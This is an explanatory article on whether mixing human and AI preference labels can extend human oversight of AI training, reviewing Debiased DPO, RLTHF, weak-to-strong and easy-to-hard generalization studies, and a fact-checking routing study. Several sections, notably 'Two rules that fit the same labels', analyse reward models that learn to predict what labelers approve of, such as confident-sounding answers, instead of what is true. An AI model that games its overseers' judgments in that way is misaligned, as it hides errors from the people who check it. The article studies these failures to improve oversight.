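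The weight doesn't correct for a difference in prompts between the two sets, although the paper's abstract mentions "heterogeneous prompt-response distributions". Every probability in the formula is conditional on the prompt $x$, and in the theory the prompts for both sets come from one collection. So the weight makes no adjustment if people label simple coding requests while the judge labels requests for whole code bases. A developer could multiply it by a ratio of prompt frequencies, but that would mean dividing by zero for any kind of prompt missing from the human set.

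The theory also assumes that the responses overlap, because the weights become extreme when relevant responses have almost no chance of appearing. A human-labeled set that contains only an older model's clumsy bugs helps little with a newer model's subtle ones.

The paper also bounds how far the trained policy falls short of an ideal one, which is again the policy that fits human preferences. In that bound, the error from the human set is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which people and the judge disagree. If they disagree on a tenth of pairs, 1,000 human labels count as 10,000 in this term.

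### What the experiments on Debiased DPO tested

For the main experiments, the researchers started with datasets of preference labels that they treated as correct. They created "AI labels" by flipping 40% of these at random, then restored the correct labels on a random 20% of pairs to serve as the human set. They compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the pooled labels, and with DPO trained on all the correct labels as an upper reference point.

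The table gives win rates. For movie reviews, a classifier checked whether the policy's text was more positive than the starting model's. For summaries and dialogue, a language model compared the policy's responses with reference responses from the datasets. The last row comes from a separate test with real AI labels.

| Task (low-randomness sampling where varied) | Pooled labels | Debiased DPO | All correct labels |
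|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the three tests with flipped labels, Debiased DPO closed between 77% and 92% of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on correct ones. When the policies sampled their responses with more randomness, it slightly outperformed training on correct labels on summaries and dialogue.

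These are large gains, but random flips are a mild kind of error. Suppose people favor one response 73% of the time. Flipping 40% of their labels at random reduces that share to about 55%, and the score gap a reward model would learn shrinks from 1 to about 0.18. The model would still favor the better response. An AI judge with a blind spot can reverse the gap on one kind of case and leave it unchanged on others, and none of the flipped datasets contained such an error. The human set was also a random sample of the AI-labeled pairs, so the two sets did not differ in their prompts or responses, and there was no difference for the density ratio to correct.

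The test with real AI labels is more informative. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was the judge, and the much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs, and Debiased DPO closed about 60% of the gap. Qwen3-30B also graded the results, so "correct" again meant matching the preferences of the stand-in, not those of actual people.

In a test of the paper's companion method, which estimates preference probabilities without assuming a reward model, Qwen3-30B served as the low-quality judge and gpt-oss-20b stood in for people. The two models agreed on 78% of pairs. Debiasing raised the win rate over the pooled baseline by only 1.4 points at low randomness and 2.3 at high. Qwen3-30B was the source of bias here but had been the standard in the other experiment, and the mathematics worked the same way in both. A developer therefore has to decide whose labels should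 be the target, because the method doesn't determine this.

### How many labels debiasing can save

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for the saving. Let $R^2$ be the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With far more AI verdicts than human ones, and with the best possible weight on the judge, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to

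$$\frac{n_{\text{with judge}}}{n_{\text{people only}}} \approx 1-R^2$$

An $R^2$ of 0.5 halves the number of human labels needed, and an $R^2$ of 0.9 cuts it by 90%. Chen and colleagues show that, for estimating a single average, no unbiased method can do better when the samples are large. Adding more AI verdicts doesn't raise the limit on this saving, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labeled set.

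For balanced yes-or-no labels and a judge that is equally likely to err in either direction, the share of human labels saved, $R^2$, is $(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy. A judge that matches the human labels 92% of the time saves 71% of them, while one that matches 65% of the time saves only 9%. Debiasing therefore saves the least where the AI judge is weakest, which is often where human labels are most expensive.

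Rare failures are harder still. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are unsafe, and the judge catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. The judge is right about 94% of the time, but its $R^2$ is only about 0.33 under the formulas that Chen and colleagues give for binary labels. More than half of the responses it flags are safe. A judge that flagged 5% of responses at random would be right 90.5% of the time but would save no human labeling.

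*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the rule to machine translation, ranking automatic metrics by a "saving ratio", the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences, averaged over pairs of translation systems. A ratio of 0.4 means that evaluators could reach the same conclusion with about 40% fewer human-rated segments. Because the correlation is squared, a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation saves as much annotation as one that consistently prefers the better one. Gao and colleagues therefore describe automatic metrics as tools for cutting the cost of annotation, not for replacing human judgment.

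The limit is tighter for evaluations of the most capable models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the ground truth is at most 0.5. Debiasing can then at most halve the number of ground-truth labels needed, however many AI verdicts are available.

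A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge misgrades 10 of the 100 answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the ground-truth labels is then 0.44, so an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 of those labels without the judge still needs about 560 with it.

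Without debiasing, a weaker judge can reverse the ranking of the models it grades. This happens when the models all answer correctly whenever the judge does, and differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer then contradicts the judge and lowers the model's score. Dorner and colleagues illustrate this by using GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and hypothetical, strictly better versions of it. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but the better a version was, the lower it scored.

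They also measured how many ground-truth labels leading 2024 models could save on real benchmarks. On MMLU's exam questions, the models' yes-or-no verdicts doubled the value of the ground-truth labels only when the model under evaluation was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with expert comparisons, the verdicts came close to doubling that value for some models but never did. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped a little.

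The proof applies only to labels sampled at random and to tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. If checking is much easier than answering, the judge may well be that accurate even when it couldn't have produced the answer itself.

Most importantly for hybrid labeling, the proof is about evaluation, specifically estimating one model's average score. A reward model has to learn which of two responses is better across many kinds of pairs, and what it learns from one label can improve its judgments of other pairs. So the factor of two doesn't imply that hybrid training data saves at most half of the human labels. The proof also doesn't cover developers who choose which cases people see.

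### What RLTHF shows

*RLTHF* reports savings far beyond a factor of two. The proof does not cover its method, both because the method trains a reward model and because it sends people only the pairs they are most likely to correct.

To find those pairs, the developers train a reward model on the AI labels and rank the whole dataset by how strongly the model supports each label. The lowest-ranked pairs are those where the model predicts the opposite of the label it was trained on, usually because similar pairs had the opposite label. The developers flip the labels at the very bottom, and people review the pairs just above those. For the next round of training, they repeat each human label several times and leave out many of the doubtful AI labels.

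GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. After several rounds, with human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model matched the dataset's human labels 89.6% of the time. On Reddit summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data.

Selecting which pairs humans labeled made the gain per human label on HH-RLHF almost 16 times as large as choosing pairs at random. In a separate test that started from a cheaper model's labels, five rounds without any human labels raised agreement only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%, so the AI could not have achieved most of that improvement without human labels.

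However, the researchers used a model to change some of the "human" labels in these figures. Both datasets contain many annotation mistakes, so the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped those that conflicted most with its scores. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They used the resulting labels as ground truth in every experiment, including as the simulated annotators' answers. They defend the change by showing that a policy trained on the flipped labels did better than one trained on the originals. But labels revised with one reward model are probably easier for another reward model to match. The revision also relied on every human label in the dataset, and the 6% doesn't include those.

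Another result could be taken for an extension of oversight, because on HH-RLHF a policy trained on RLTHF's hybrid labels did better than policies trained on full human labels or on AI labels alone. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy's responses with those of a model without preference training. The policy trained on RLTHF's labels won 58.1% of comparisons, the one trained on full human labels won 55.7%, and the one trained on AI labels alone won 49.2%.

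The researchers attribute this result to their method filtering out noisy and biased labels. To the extent that the noise is random, more human labels per pair would also remove it, so this is another saving. The tests also mostly use everyday requests and Reddit posts, with an AI model as the grader. Showing that the method extends oversight would require a comparison on hard cases with known right answers.

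Agreement with human labels can't show that hybrid labeling extends oversight, because a reward model that copies people's mistakes scores higher than one that avoids them. When people can reliably check a pair of responses, their labels are close to ground truth, so a high score at a low price is good evidence that hybrid labeling saves money. On hard pairs, the same score shows only how closely the reward model imitates the labelers.

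### An error that the human set can't show

An invented example puts these limits together. A company has 100,000 response pairs. Its labelers can reliably judge 80% of them, and the rest are hard. The AI judge labels all the pairs and is right on 92% of the checkable ones and 65% of the hard ones. Its true accuracy is therefore

$$0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.866$$

The company asks people to label 2,000 pairs that they can judge, and the AI judge turns out to be right on 92% of them, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Its true accuracy across all pairs is 86.6%, far outside that range. If the company pays for 20,000 labels of the same kind, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points, but the estimate stays at about 92%. The 20,000 hard pairs still have 7,000 wrong labels, more than the 6,400 on all the checkable pairs.

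Debiasing removes only part of the judge's bias. Suppose that each of the judge's errors favors the longer response, and that the longer response is really better in exactly half of all pairs. The judge then picks the longer one in 63.4% of pairs. On the checkable pairs that humans labeled, it does so 8 points too often, so the corrected estimate is 55.4%. This is still 5.4 points too high because the judge's bias is much larger on hard pairs than on checkable ones.

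The natural response is to include hard pairs in the human-labeled set. Suppose the labelers are right on 55% of them, a little better than chance. The table compares the wrong labels the AI judge would produce with those that people would produce if they labeled everything.

| | Checkable pairs (80,000) | Hard pairs (20,000) | All pairs (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the AI judge | 6,400 | 7,000 | 13,400 |
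| Wrong labels from people | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Debiasing moves the labels toward the human ones. If it succeeds completely, overall accuracy rises from 86.6% to 91%, but accuracy on the hard pairs, where the company most needed help, falls from 65% to 55%. On those pairs, debiasing replaces the judge's 7,000 errors with 9,000 human ones.

The company would do better to correct the judge on checkable pairs and keep its labels on hard ones. That would leave 7,000 wrong labels, the outcome the skeptical argument predicts. But the company can't tell from its data that it should do this. If people and the judge make errors independently, they agree on 51.5% of the hard pairs. They would agree just as often if people were right on 65% of those pairs and the judge on 55%, in which case the company should follow its labelers.

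Splitting the data into groups could help in some cases. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out that judges are rarely equally reliable on every case, and that a single error rate mixes easy cases with difficult ones. They group cases by the judge's confidence and estimate its error rates within each group. In their evaluation experiments, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

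Grouping by confidence works if the AI judge has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. If it gets some type of case wrong with high confidence, those errors are in the high-confidence group along with thousands of correct judgments. Like every correction of this kind, the method also needs reliable labels from each group. More AI judges can't replace those labels, because their scores may all contain the same error.

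The outlook could be better than the example suggests if the labelers' mistakes are random. If people are wrong on 45% of hard pairs because they are partly guessing, a reward model trained on enough of their labels could still learn to favor the right response. It could even overcome the judge's blind spot, because people would be right slightly more than half the time on pairs that the judge always gets wrong. But distinguishing 55% from 50% takes almost 800 labels for each kind of pair (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). Unlimited human labels would find the same signal, so this would still be a saving rather than an extension of oversight. If the labelers share a misconception, more of their labels would only reinforce it.

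The other concerns the judge's mistakes and offers a real prospect of extending oversight. Debiased DPO corrects a training loss, so its effect isn't confined to the pairs that people labeled. Suppose 4,000 of the judge's 7,000 errors on hard pairs come from the same preference for length that causes its errors on checkable ones. A human set of checkable pairs might teach the reward model to disregard length everywhere. Accuracy on hard pairs could then rise to 85%, well above that of both the people and the judge. But a reward model that had learned to disregard length only on checkable pairs would score just as well on the human set, so the company would need other evidence that the correction also worked on hard pairs.

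## Whether judgment learned on easy cases carries over to hard ones

Researchers can train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones whose answers they already know. They keep those answers out of the training data and use them to grade the model. These experiments matter for hybrid labeling because transfer from easy problems to hard ones is the main way a small set of human labels could extend oversight to problems too hard for people to judge.

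### Two rules that fit the same labels

Leike's proposal relies on labels for checkable cases to elicit knowledge that the model already has. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) similarly hypothesize that easy data elicits this knowledge regardless of how hard the questions are.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove, for a simplified reward model, that a weaker model's labels can help a strong model build on what it learned in pretraining. The quality that matters corresponds to one direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and pretraining has narrowed the search to a subspace of $s$ dimensions. The strong model can then find the direction with roughly $s^{3/2}$ examples labeled by the weaker model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if $d$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 100, that is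 about 1,000 examples, compared with something like 10,000 for a learner without the head start. The proof assumes that the weaker model's own direction is already almost exactly right, and its remaining error limits how accurate the strong model can become. The experiments used synthetic data.

Alternatively, the model may learn to predict what labelers would approve of, which fits the labels on checkable cases about as well as the truth does. Elicitation doesn't favor the truth, because a model trained on human writing probably represents what people believe very well, and the labels could elicit that instead.

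The labelers' few mistakes make the problem worse by favoring a reward model that predicts the labelers over one that tracks correctness. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and 150 of those favor an answer because it sounds confident. A model that tracks correctness contradicts all 200, while one that predicts the labelers, including their preference for confident answers, contradicts only 50 and so fits the training data better.

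### Correct labels on easier problems

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college physics, and sorted them by measures such as grade level, expert ratings of difficulty and the number of reasoning steps. They fitted language models to easy questions only and tested them on hard ones. For comparison, they tested the same models with hard training questions and with no training questions at all. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

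$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is accuracy on the hard test questions. If a model gets 50% of college questions right with no examples, 60% with college examples and 58% with high-school examples, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. In the experiments, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

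In some of these tests, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Ten third-grade science questions can't teach a model college chemistry, so the improvement must have come from knowledge it already had. That supports the elicitation account, but it also suggests that the examples may have conveyed little beyond the format of the task, in which case hard examples would have had little advantage over easy ones.

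Hase and colleagues also found that training on easy questions can improve performance on hard ones more than training on the hard questions themselves, when the hard labels contain more errors. They note that physics experts can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized questions wrong. The finding comes close to extending oversight, but they warn that performance may begin to fall when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large enough. That gap would be very large when overseeing systems beyond human ability.

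These models answered questions rather than grading answers, which is what a reward model has to do. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested grading directly. They trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The reward models learned to judge individual steps as well as final answers. For each problem in levels 4 and 5, the policy wrote many solutions. The researchers then added up the reward model's scores for solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

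This beat a simple majority vote among the solutions, and by more on the harder problems. The same approach worked for code, where a reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% for a single program from the same 34-billion-parameter model, and 3% of competition-level problems, compared with 0%. What these graders learned on easy problems evidently helped them tell good solutions from bad ones on hard problems.

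Sun and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter policies (PPO and iterative DPO are training algorithms).

| Policy, first trained on levels 1–3 | Levels 1–3 (% solved) | Levels 4–5 (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on easy problems, scored by final answer | 50.8 | 15.3 |
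| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Iterative DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that the best policy solved 34.0% of all test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on every level. But most of the gain came on the easy levels. Accuracy on the roughly 260 hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more solved, which could easily be chance. With iterative DPO, hard accuracy fell. The researchers also chose when to stop each training run by checking accuracy on a validation set drawn from all five levels, so answers to hard problems still influenced training. A developer without known answers to hard problems couldn't do this.

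The evidence for ranking finished solutions is therefore much better than the evidence for training a policy, at least in this experiment.

### Faulty labels from a weaker teacher

Hase and Sun and their colleagues gave their models correct labels on easier problems. Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, where the labels cover the same kind of problem as the test but are often wrong. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They then trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

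$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0% means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 100% means that the teacher's errors cost it nothing. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the procedure with GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. On science questions the teacher scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, so

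$$\text{PGR} = \frac{77.9-64.7}{93.4-64.7} = \frac{13.2}{28.7} \approx 46\%$$

With the same two models, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage of text rose only from 64.9% to 65.9%, against a ceiling of 89.9%, for a PGR of 4%. How much of the gap a student recovers depends on the task as well as the models.

In the original 2023 experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident predictions when the smaller model disagreed brought it close to GPT-3.5-level performance. OpenAI stressed in its announcement that GPT-4 was right even on hard problems that the smaller model had gotten wrong.

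Results were weakest on reward modeling, the task that matters most for hybrid labeling. Burns and colleagues used comparisons from ChatGPT's training data and recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap with plain training. They did better when they first trained the strong model to write responses like those in the data, without showing it the preference labels. This fits the idea that labels elicit something the model already represents, since the extra step made it easier to elicit without adding new judgments. Even so, they concluded that methods like RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

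PGR can also make a teacher look more useful than it was, because it counts what the student could already do as a gain from the labels. In a later experiment on hard competition mathematics, reported in Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), *Trust Functions*, the teacher solved 4.3% of the problems. The student solved 18.9% before any training and 27.4% after training on correct labels, so the untrained student already had a PGR of 63%. Hase and colleagues used the untrained model as their baseline for this reason. The three-way test of hybrid labeling includes a reward model trained on AI labels alone for a similar reason.

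### Random errors and learned errors

A student model can outperform its teacher only where it does not copy the teacher's errors, so the kind of errors the teacher makes matters more than how many it makes.

Suppose two teachers each label 90% of pairs correctly. The first flips a random 10% of its labels. A student with enough data can average out these errors and be right nearly always. The second teacher is wrong on exactly the 10% of pairs in which the worse response cites invented sources. A student that learns this pattern will end up at 90%. If the ceiling is 100%, the PGR is nearly 100% with the first teacher and 0% with the second, even though the teachers are equally accurate.

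What the student is able to represent also makes a difference. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear learners that minimize squared error. In the simplest case, where the student finds the best fit within the set of functions it can express, its error is

$$R_{\text{student}} = A + \lVert Pe\rVert^2$$

Here $e$ is the teacher's error, $Pe$ is the part of it that the student can express, and $A$ is the error the student would have made with perfect labels. The student inherits all of $Pe$ and filters out the rest of $e$. Li and Cai give an example with two situations. The teachers' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen if one component of the teacher's error contributed 4 to the squared error and another contributed 1, while $A$ contributed 2. The student's squared error would be 2 + 1 = 3 if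 it could express only the smaller component, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it could express only the larger one.

If a student can express both the correct answer and all of its teacher's errors, and it fits the teacher's labels completely, it gains nothing over the teacher. This could limit large language models, which can express a great deal. In practice they do surpass weaker teachers, partly because developers don't let them fit the labels completely. Awano and Suzuki note that Burns and colleagues had to stop training early to keep the student from overfitting to its teacher. Knowledge that the student has and the teacher lacks also seems to help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a 60% accurate student can learn from a 70% accurate teacher and reach 75%.

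Experiments with small models as teachers may understate the danger from human labels. Some of GPT-2's mistakes on a science quiz are probably haphazard, and a much larger model may not already represent them. But human misconceptions appear often in the text that language models learn from, so they should be easy for a student model to represent and therefore to copy.

Developers can't tell from unlabeled data which situation they are in. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the students trained on those labels are identical. In one, training on a given teacher's labels lowers the squared error by 3, and in the other it raises it by 1. A few clean labels can show which situation applies. When a developer is deciding how to weight several teachers, the number of clean labels needed depends on the number of teachers and how they differ, not on the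 size of the student. But, as with debiasing, people can't supply such labels on hard cases.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

Most weak-to-strong experiments draw the training and test examples from one source. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on preference data from sources not used in training. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half of the labeled examples and had it relabel the other half. They then trained a larger model on the new labels and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

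The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3. The teacher has 1 billion parameters and the larger models have 8 billion. ANCHOR is the remedy Le and colleagues propose.

| Trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 (%) | Anthropic Helpful (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, plain training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
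| Student, confidence loss | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

With plain training, the student's PGR on HelpSteer3 was 32%, which looks like a modest success, but the same student was barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its own teacher on HelpSteer3 but much better than the plain student on both unfamiliar datasets. This is the validation problem from the skeptical argument, since a developer who had only HelpSteer3 labels and picked the model that scored best on them would have chosen the plain student over the one that transferred better.

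Most of the losses, however, came from the change of dataset rather than from weak labels. A large model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels reached 72.6% on that dataset, while one trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached only 61.0%. Averaged over all the pairs of datasets, plain students fell 6.4 points short of a model trained directly on the target dataset. The change of dataset accounted for 5.2 of those points, which would have been lost with the original labels too, and the teacher's errors accounted for the other 1.2. So a model trained on entirely correct human labels can still learn a standard that transfers poorly.

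The word "fail" in the paper's title is also rather strong. By the reported figures, plain students did better than their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, though the teachers also struggled with these datasets, so doing better than them isn't a demanding standard.

ANCHOR adds a penalty to training when the student's internal representations of a response move away from those of the pretrained model:

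$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda L_{\text{drift}}$$

The idea is that pretraining gives the model broadly useful representations of what makes a response good, and training on one narrow dataset distorts them. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001, the penalty discourages large changes but permits small ones. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons and cut the average loss from weak labels to 0.2 points. It increased training time by about 14% and barely reduced the 5.2-point loss from changing datasets. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the student was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, regardless of the penalty's strength.

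It's hard to tell how much these results reflect judgment, because the datasets differ in the length of prompts and responses, in who or what produced the labels (GPT-4, for UltraFeedback) and in what the labelers were asked to favor. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. A reward model may have lost accuracy on Anthropic Helpful because it judged badly, or because Anthropic's labelers wanted something different. The researchers also didn't sort the pairs by difficulty, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether judgment carries over from checkable cases to hard ones.

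The teacher in a hybrid pipeline may also be labeling unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and used its labels for corrupted ones to train a stronger model. The student ended up worse than the teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Their remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each, starting with examples on which all of them agree. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative when teachers trained on helpfulness labeled preference pairs for harmlessness. RAVEN works only if at least some of the teachers are right, and starting with unanimous examples would reinforce any error they all share.

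### Learning when to trust the teacher

Another approach is to predict which labels are wrong and leave them out. Lang and colleagues train the student to estimate the probability that it can already answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher, this raised the PGR from 46% to 65% on science questions and from 4% to 15% on the yes-or-no reading questions.

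Uzunoğlu and colleagues look inside the teacher instead. Their "trust function" is a small network that reads the teacher's internal state as it finishes an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. They trained it on problems with known answers from MATH and applied it to Omni-MATH, a harder collection, keeping only the answers it rated highest. The student, with 8 billion parameters, then trained on those and took a test of hard competition problems:

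| Labels used for training | Test problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Weak teacher's, without filtering by trust | 26.0 |
| Weak teacher's, filtered by trust | 26.6 |
| Correct answers | 27.4 |

The filtered labels gave 91% of the improvement that correct labels gave, but unfiltered labels gave 84%, so the filter added little on this test. It added more on general-knowledge questions, where a 13-billion-parameter student improved from 73.8% to 74.7% with unfiltered labels and to 80.9% with filtered ones, almost matching the 81.2% from correct labels.

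Labels from a teacher that could solve fewer than 5% of the test problems were nearly as useful as correct ones. Even after filtering, about three in ten of the labels from the harder collection were wrong. The usefulness of such flawed labels is much easier to explain if they mostly drew out skill the student already had than if the student was learning mathematics from them.

Both methods need correct answers to learn what a reliable label looks like. Checkable cases can supply them, but developers then have to rely on what the model learned there to decide when to trust its labels on cases without known answers. Lang and colleagues find that their estimate of reliability carries over from one set of questions to others, including harder ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues find that theirs carries over between datasets of the same type but gets worse when the type of task changes, for example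 from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The worst case for either method would be a blind spot, where the model is wrong but shows the same internal signs as when it is right.

### How far mathematics can stand in for other tasks

The encouraging results come mostly from mathematics, code and exam questions, which have features that many hard cases lack. The rule for a valid step in a proof is the same in an easy problem as in a hard one. A grading model that has learned the rule on short proofs can apply it to long ones, and the main risk is that it makes a mistake along the way. In judging whether a drug trial is well designed, however, an easy case might depend on whether the trial has a control group, and a hard one on how a particular disease progresses, which no number of easy cases would reveal. The model can get such a case right only if it already has the relevant knowledge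 or can work it out.

Results were weaker on tasks without an answer key. Burns and colleagues recovered about half of the gap on language tasks and a tenth on preferences. Le and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy on other people's preferences even when trained on the original labels. Preference labels are noisier than answers to math problems, which may explain some of the difference.

A more basic limitation is that answer keys are almost never wrong. Sun and colleagues and Hase and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy problems and tested them against correct answers to hard ones. At every level of difficulty, a model that had learned to predict the answer key would do as well as one that had learned to judge what is true. These results show that some standard carried over, but they can't show whether the model would still answer correctly where the labelers are wrong.

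Weak-to-strong experiments are more informative on this point, because the teacher is often wrong and the researchers know when. A student that had only learned to predict its teacher would score no higher than the teacher. Many students did score higher, so they had learned something else. But the teachers were small language models, and none of these experiments tested whether the same holds for human labelers. That test would need pairs on which most labelers confidently choose the wrong response and experts know the right one. Researchers would train a reward model only on pairs that the labelers judge correctly, then check whether its choices match the labelers' or the experts' on the pairs the labelers get wrong.

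## Whether people and AI judges make different mistakes

Even if nothing generalizes from easy cases to hard ones, hybrid labels can be more accurate than both of their sources, provided that people and the AI judge err on different cases and something shows whom to believe. Suppose a developer sends a share $q$ of the cases to people and leaves the rest to the judge. If the judge's overall accuracy is $A$, and on the routed cases people's accuracy is $h_q$ and the judge's is $a_q$, the combined labels have accuracy

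$$A_{\text{hybrid}} = A + q\,(h_q - a_q)$$

People can be less accurate than the judge overall and still improve the labels, because their overall accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a judge is 90% accurate, and the developer can identify a tenth of all cases where people are right 70% of the time and the judge 50%. Giving those cases to people would raise overall accuracy to 92%. If people do worse than the judge on the cases the developer picks, overall accuracy falls.

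### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. Three people trained in fact-checking had rated every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict of the remaining outputs, which averaged about 33 per sentence. The judge's confidence was the share of those outputs that agreed with the majority.

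The human raters were 475 crowdworkers not selected for fact-checking ability. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time.

The human majority replaced the judge's verdict on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the judge 60.5%. The formula then gives 87.7 + 0.146 × 10.8, or 89.3%, which is the accuracy Jain and colleagues report.

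The table shows roughly how many wrong labels each method produced, calculated from the reported percentages. In the last row, the people had some help from the AI.

| Source of the labels | Errors on 1,638 confident cases | Errors on 280 routed cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 125 | 111 | 236 |
| People alone, majority vote | 292 | 80 | 372 |
| Routing, unassisted people | 125 | 80 | 205 |
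| Routing, people with evidence | 125 | 43 | 168 |

Routing sentences to unassisted people removed about 30 errors. The improvement over the AI alone was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to exaggerate a gain. They acknowledge this limitation. A later round with new human ratings gave 90.3% at the same threshold, which is reassuring, although it reused the same sentences and AI verdicts.

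The study also shows that people found the sentences the AI judge got wrong somewhat harder than the others. In a separate group of unassisted crowdworkers, individual raters were right on 71.3% of the routed sentences that the judge got right and on 61.5% of those it got wrong. If the mistakes had been unrelated, these two figures would have been about equal. Still, raters were right on most of the sentences the judge got wrong. Out of 100 routed sentences, a typical rater would have corrected the judge on 24 and replaced a right verdict with a wrong one on 17, for a net gain of 7. The majority vote did better because it removed some individual mistakes.

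### What assistance added, and how practice changed it

Jain and colleagues also gave the crowdworkers parts of the AI judge's output. They compared nine versions, each with its own group of raters, against an unassisted group. Only one version significantly improved average individual accuracy on the routed sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the judge's reasoning and verdict.

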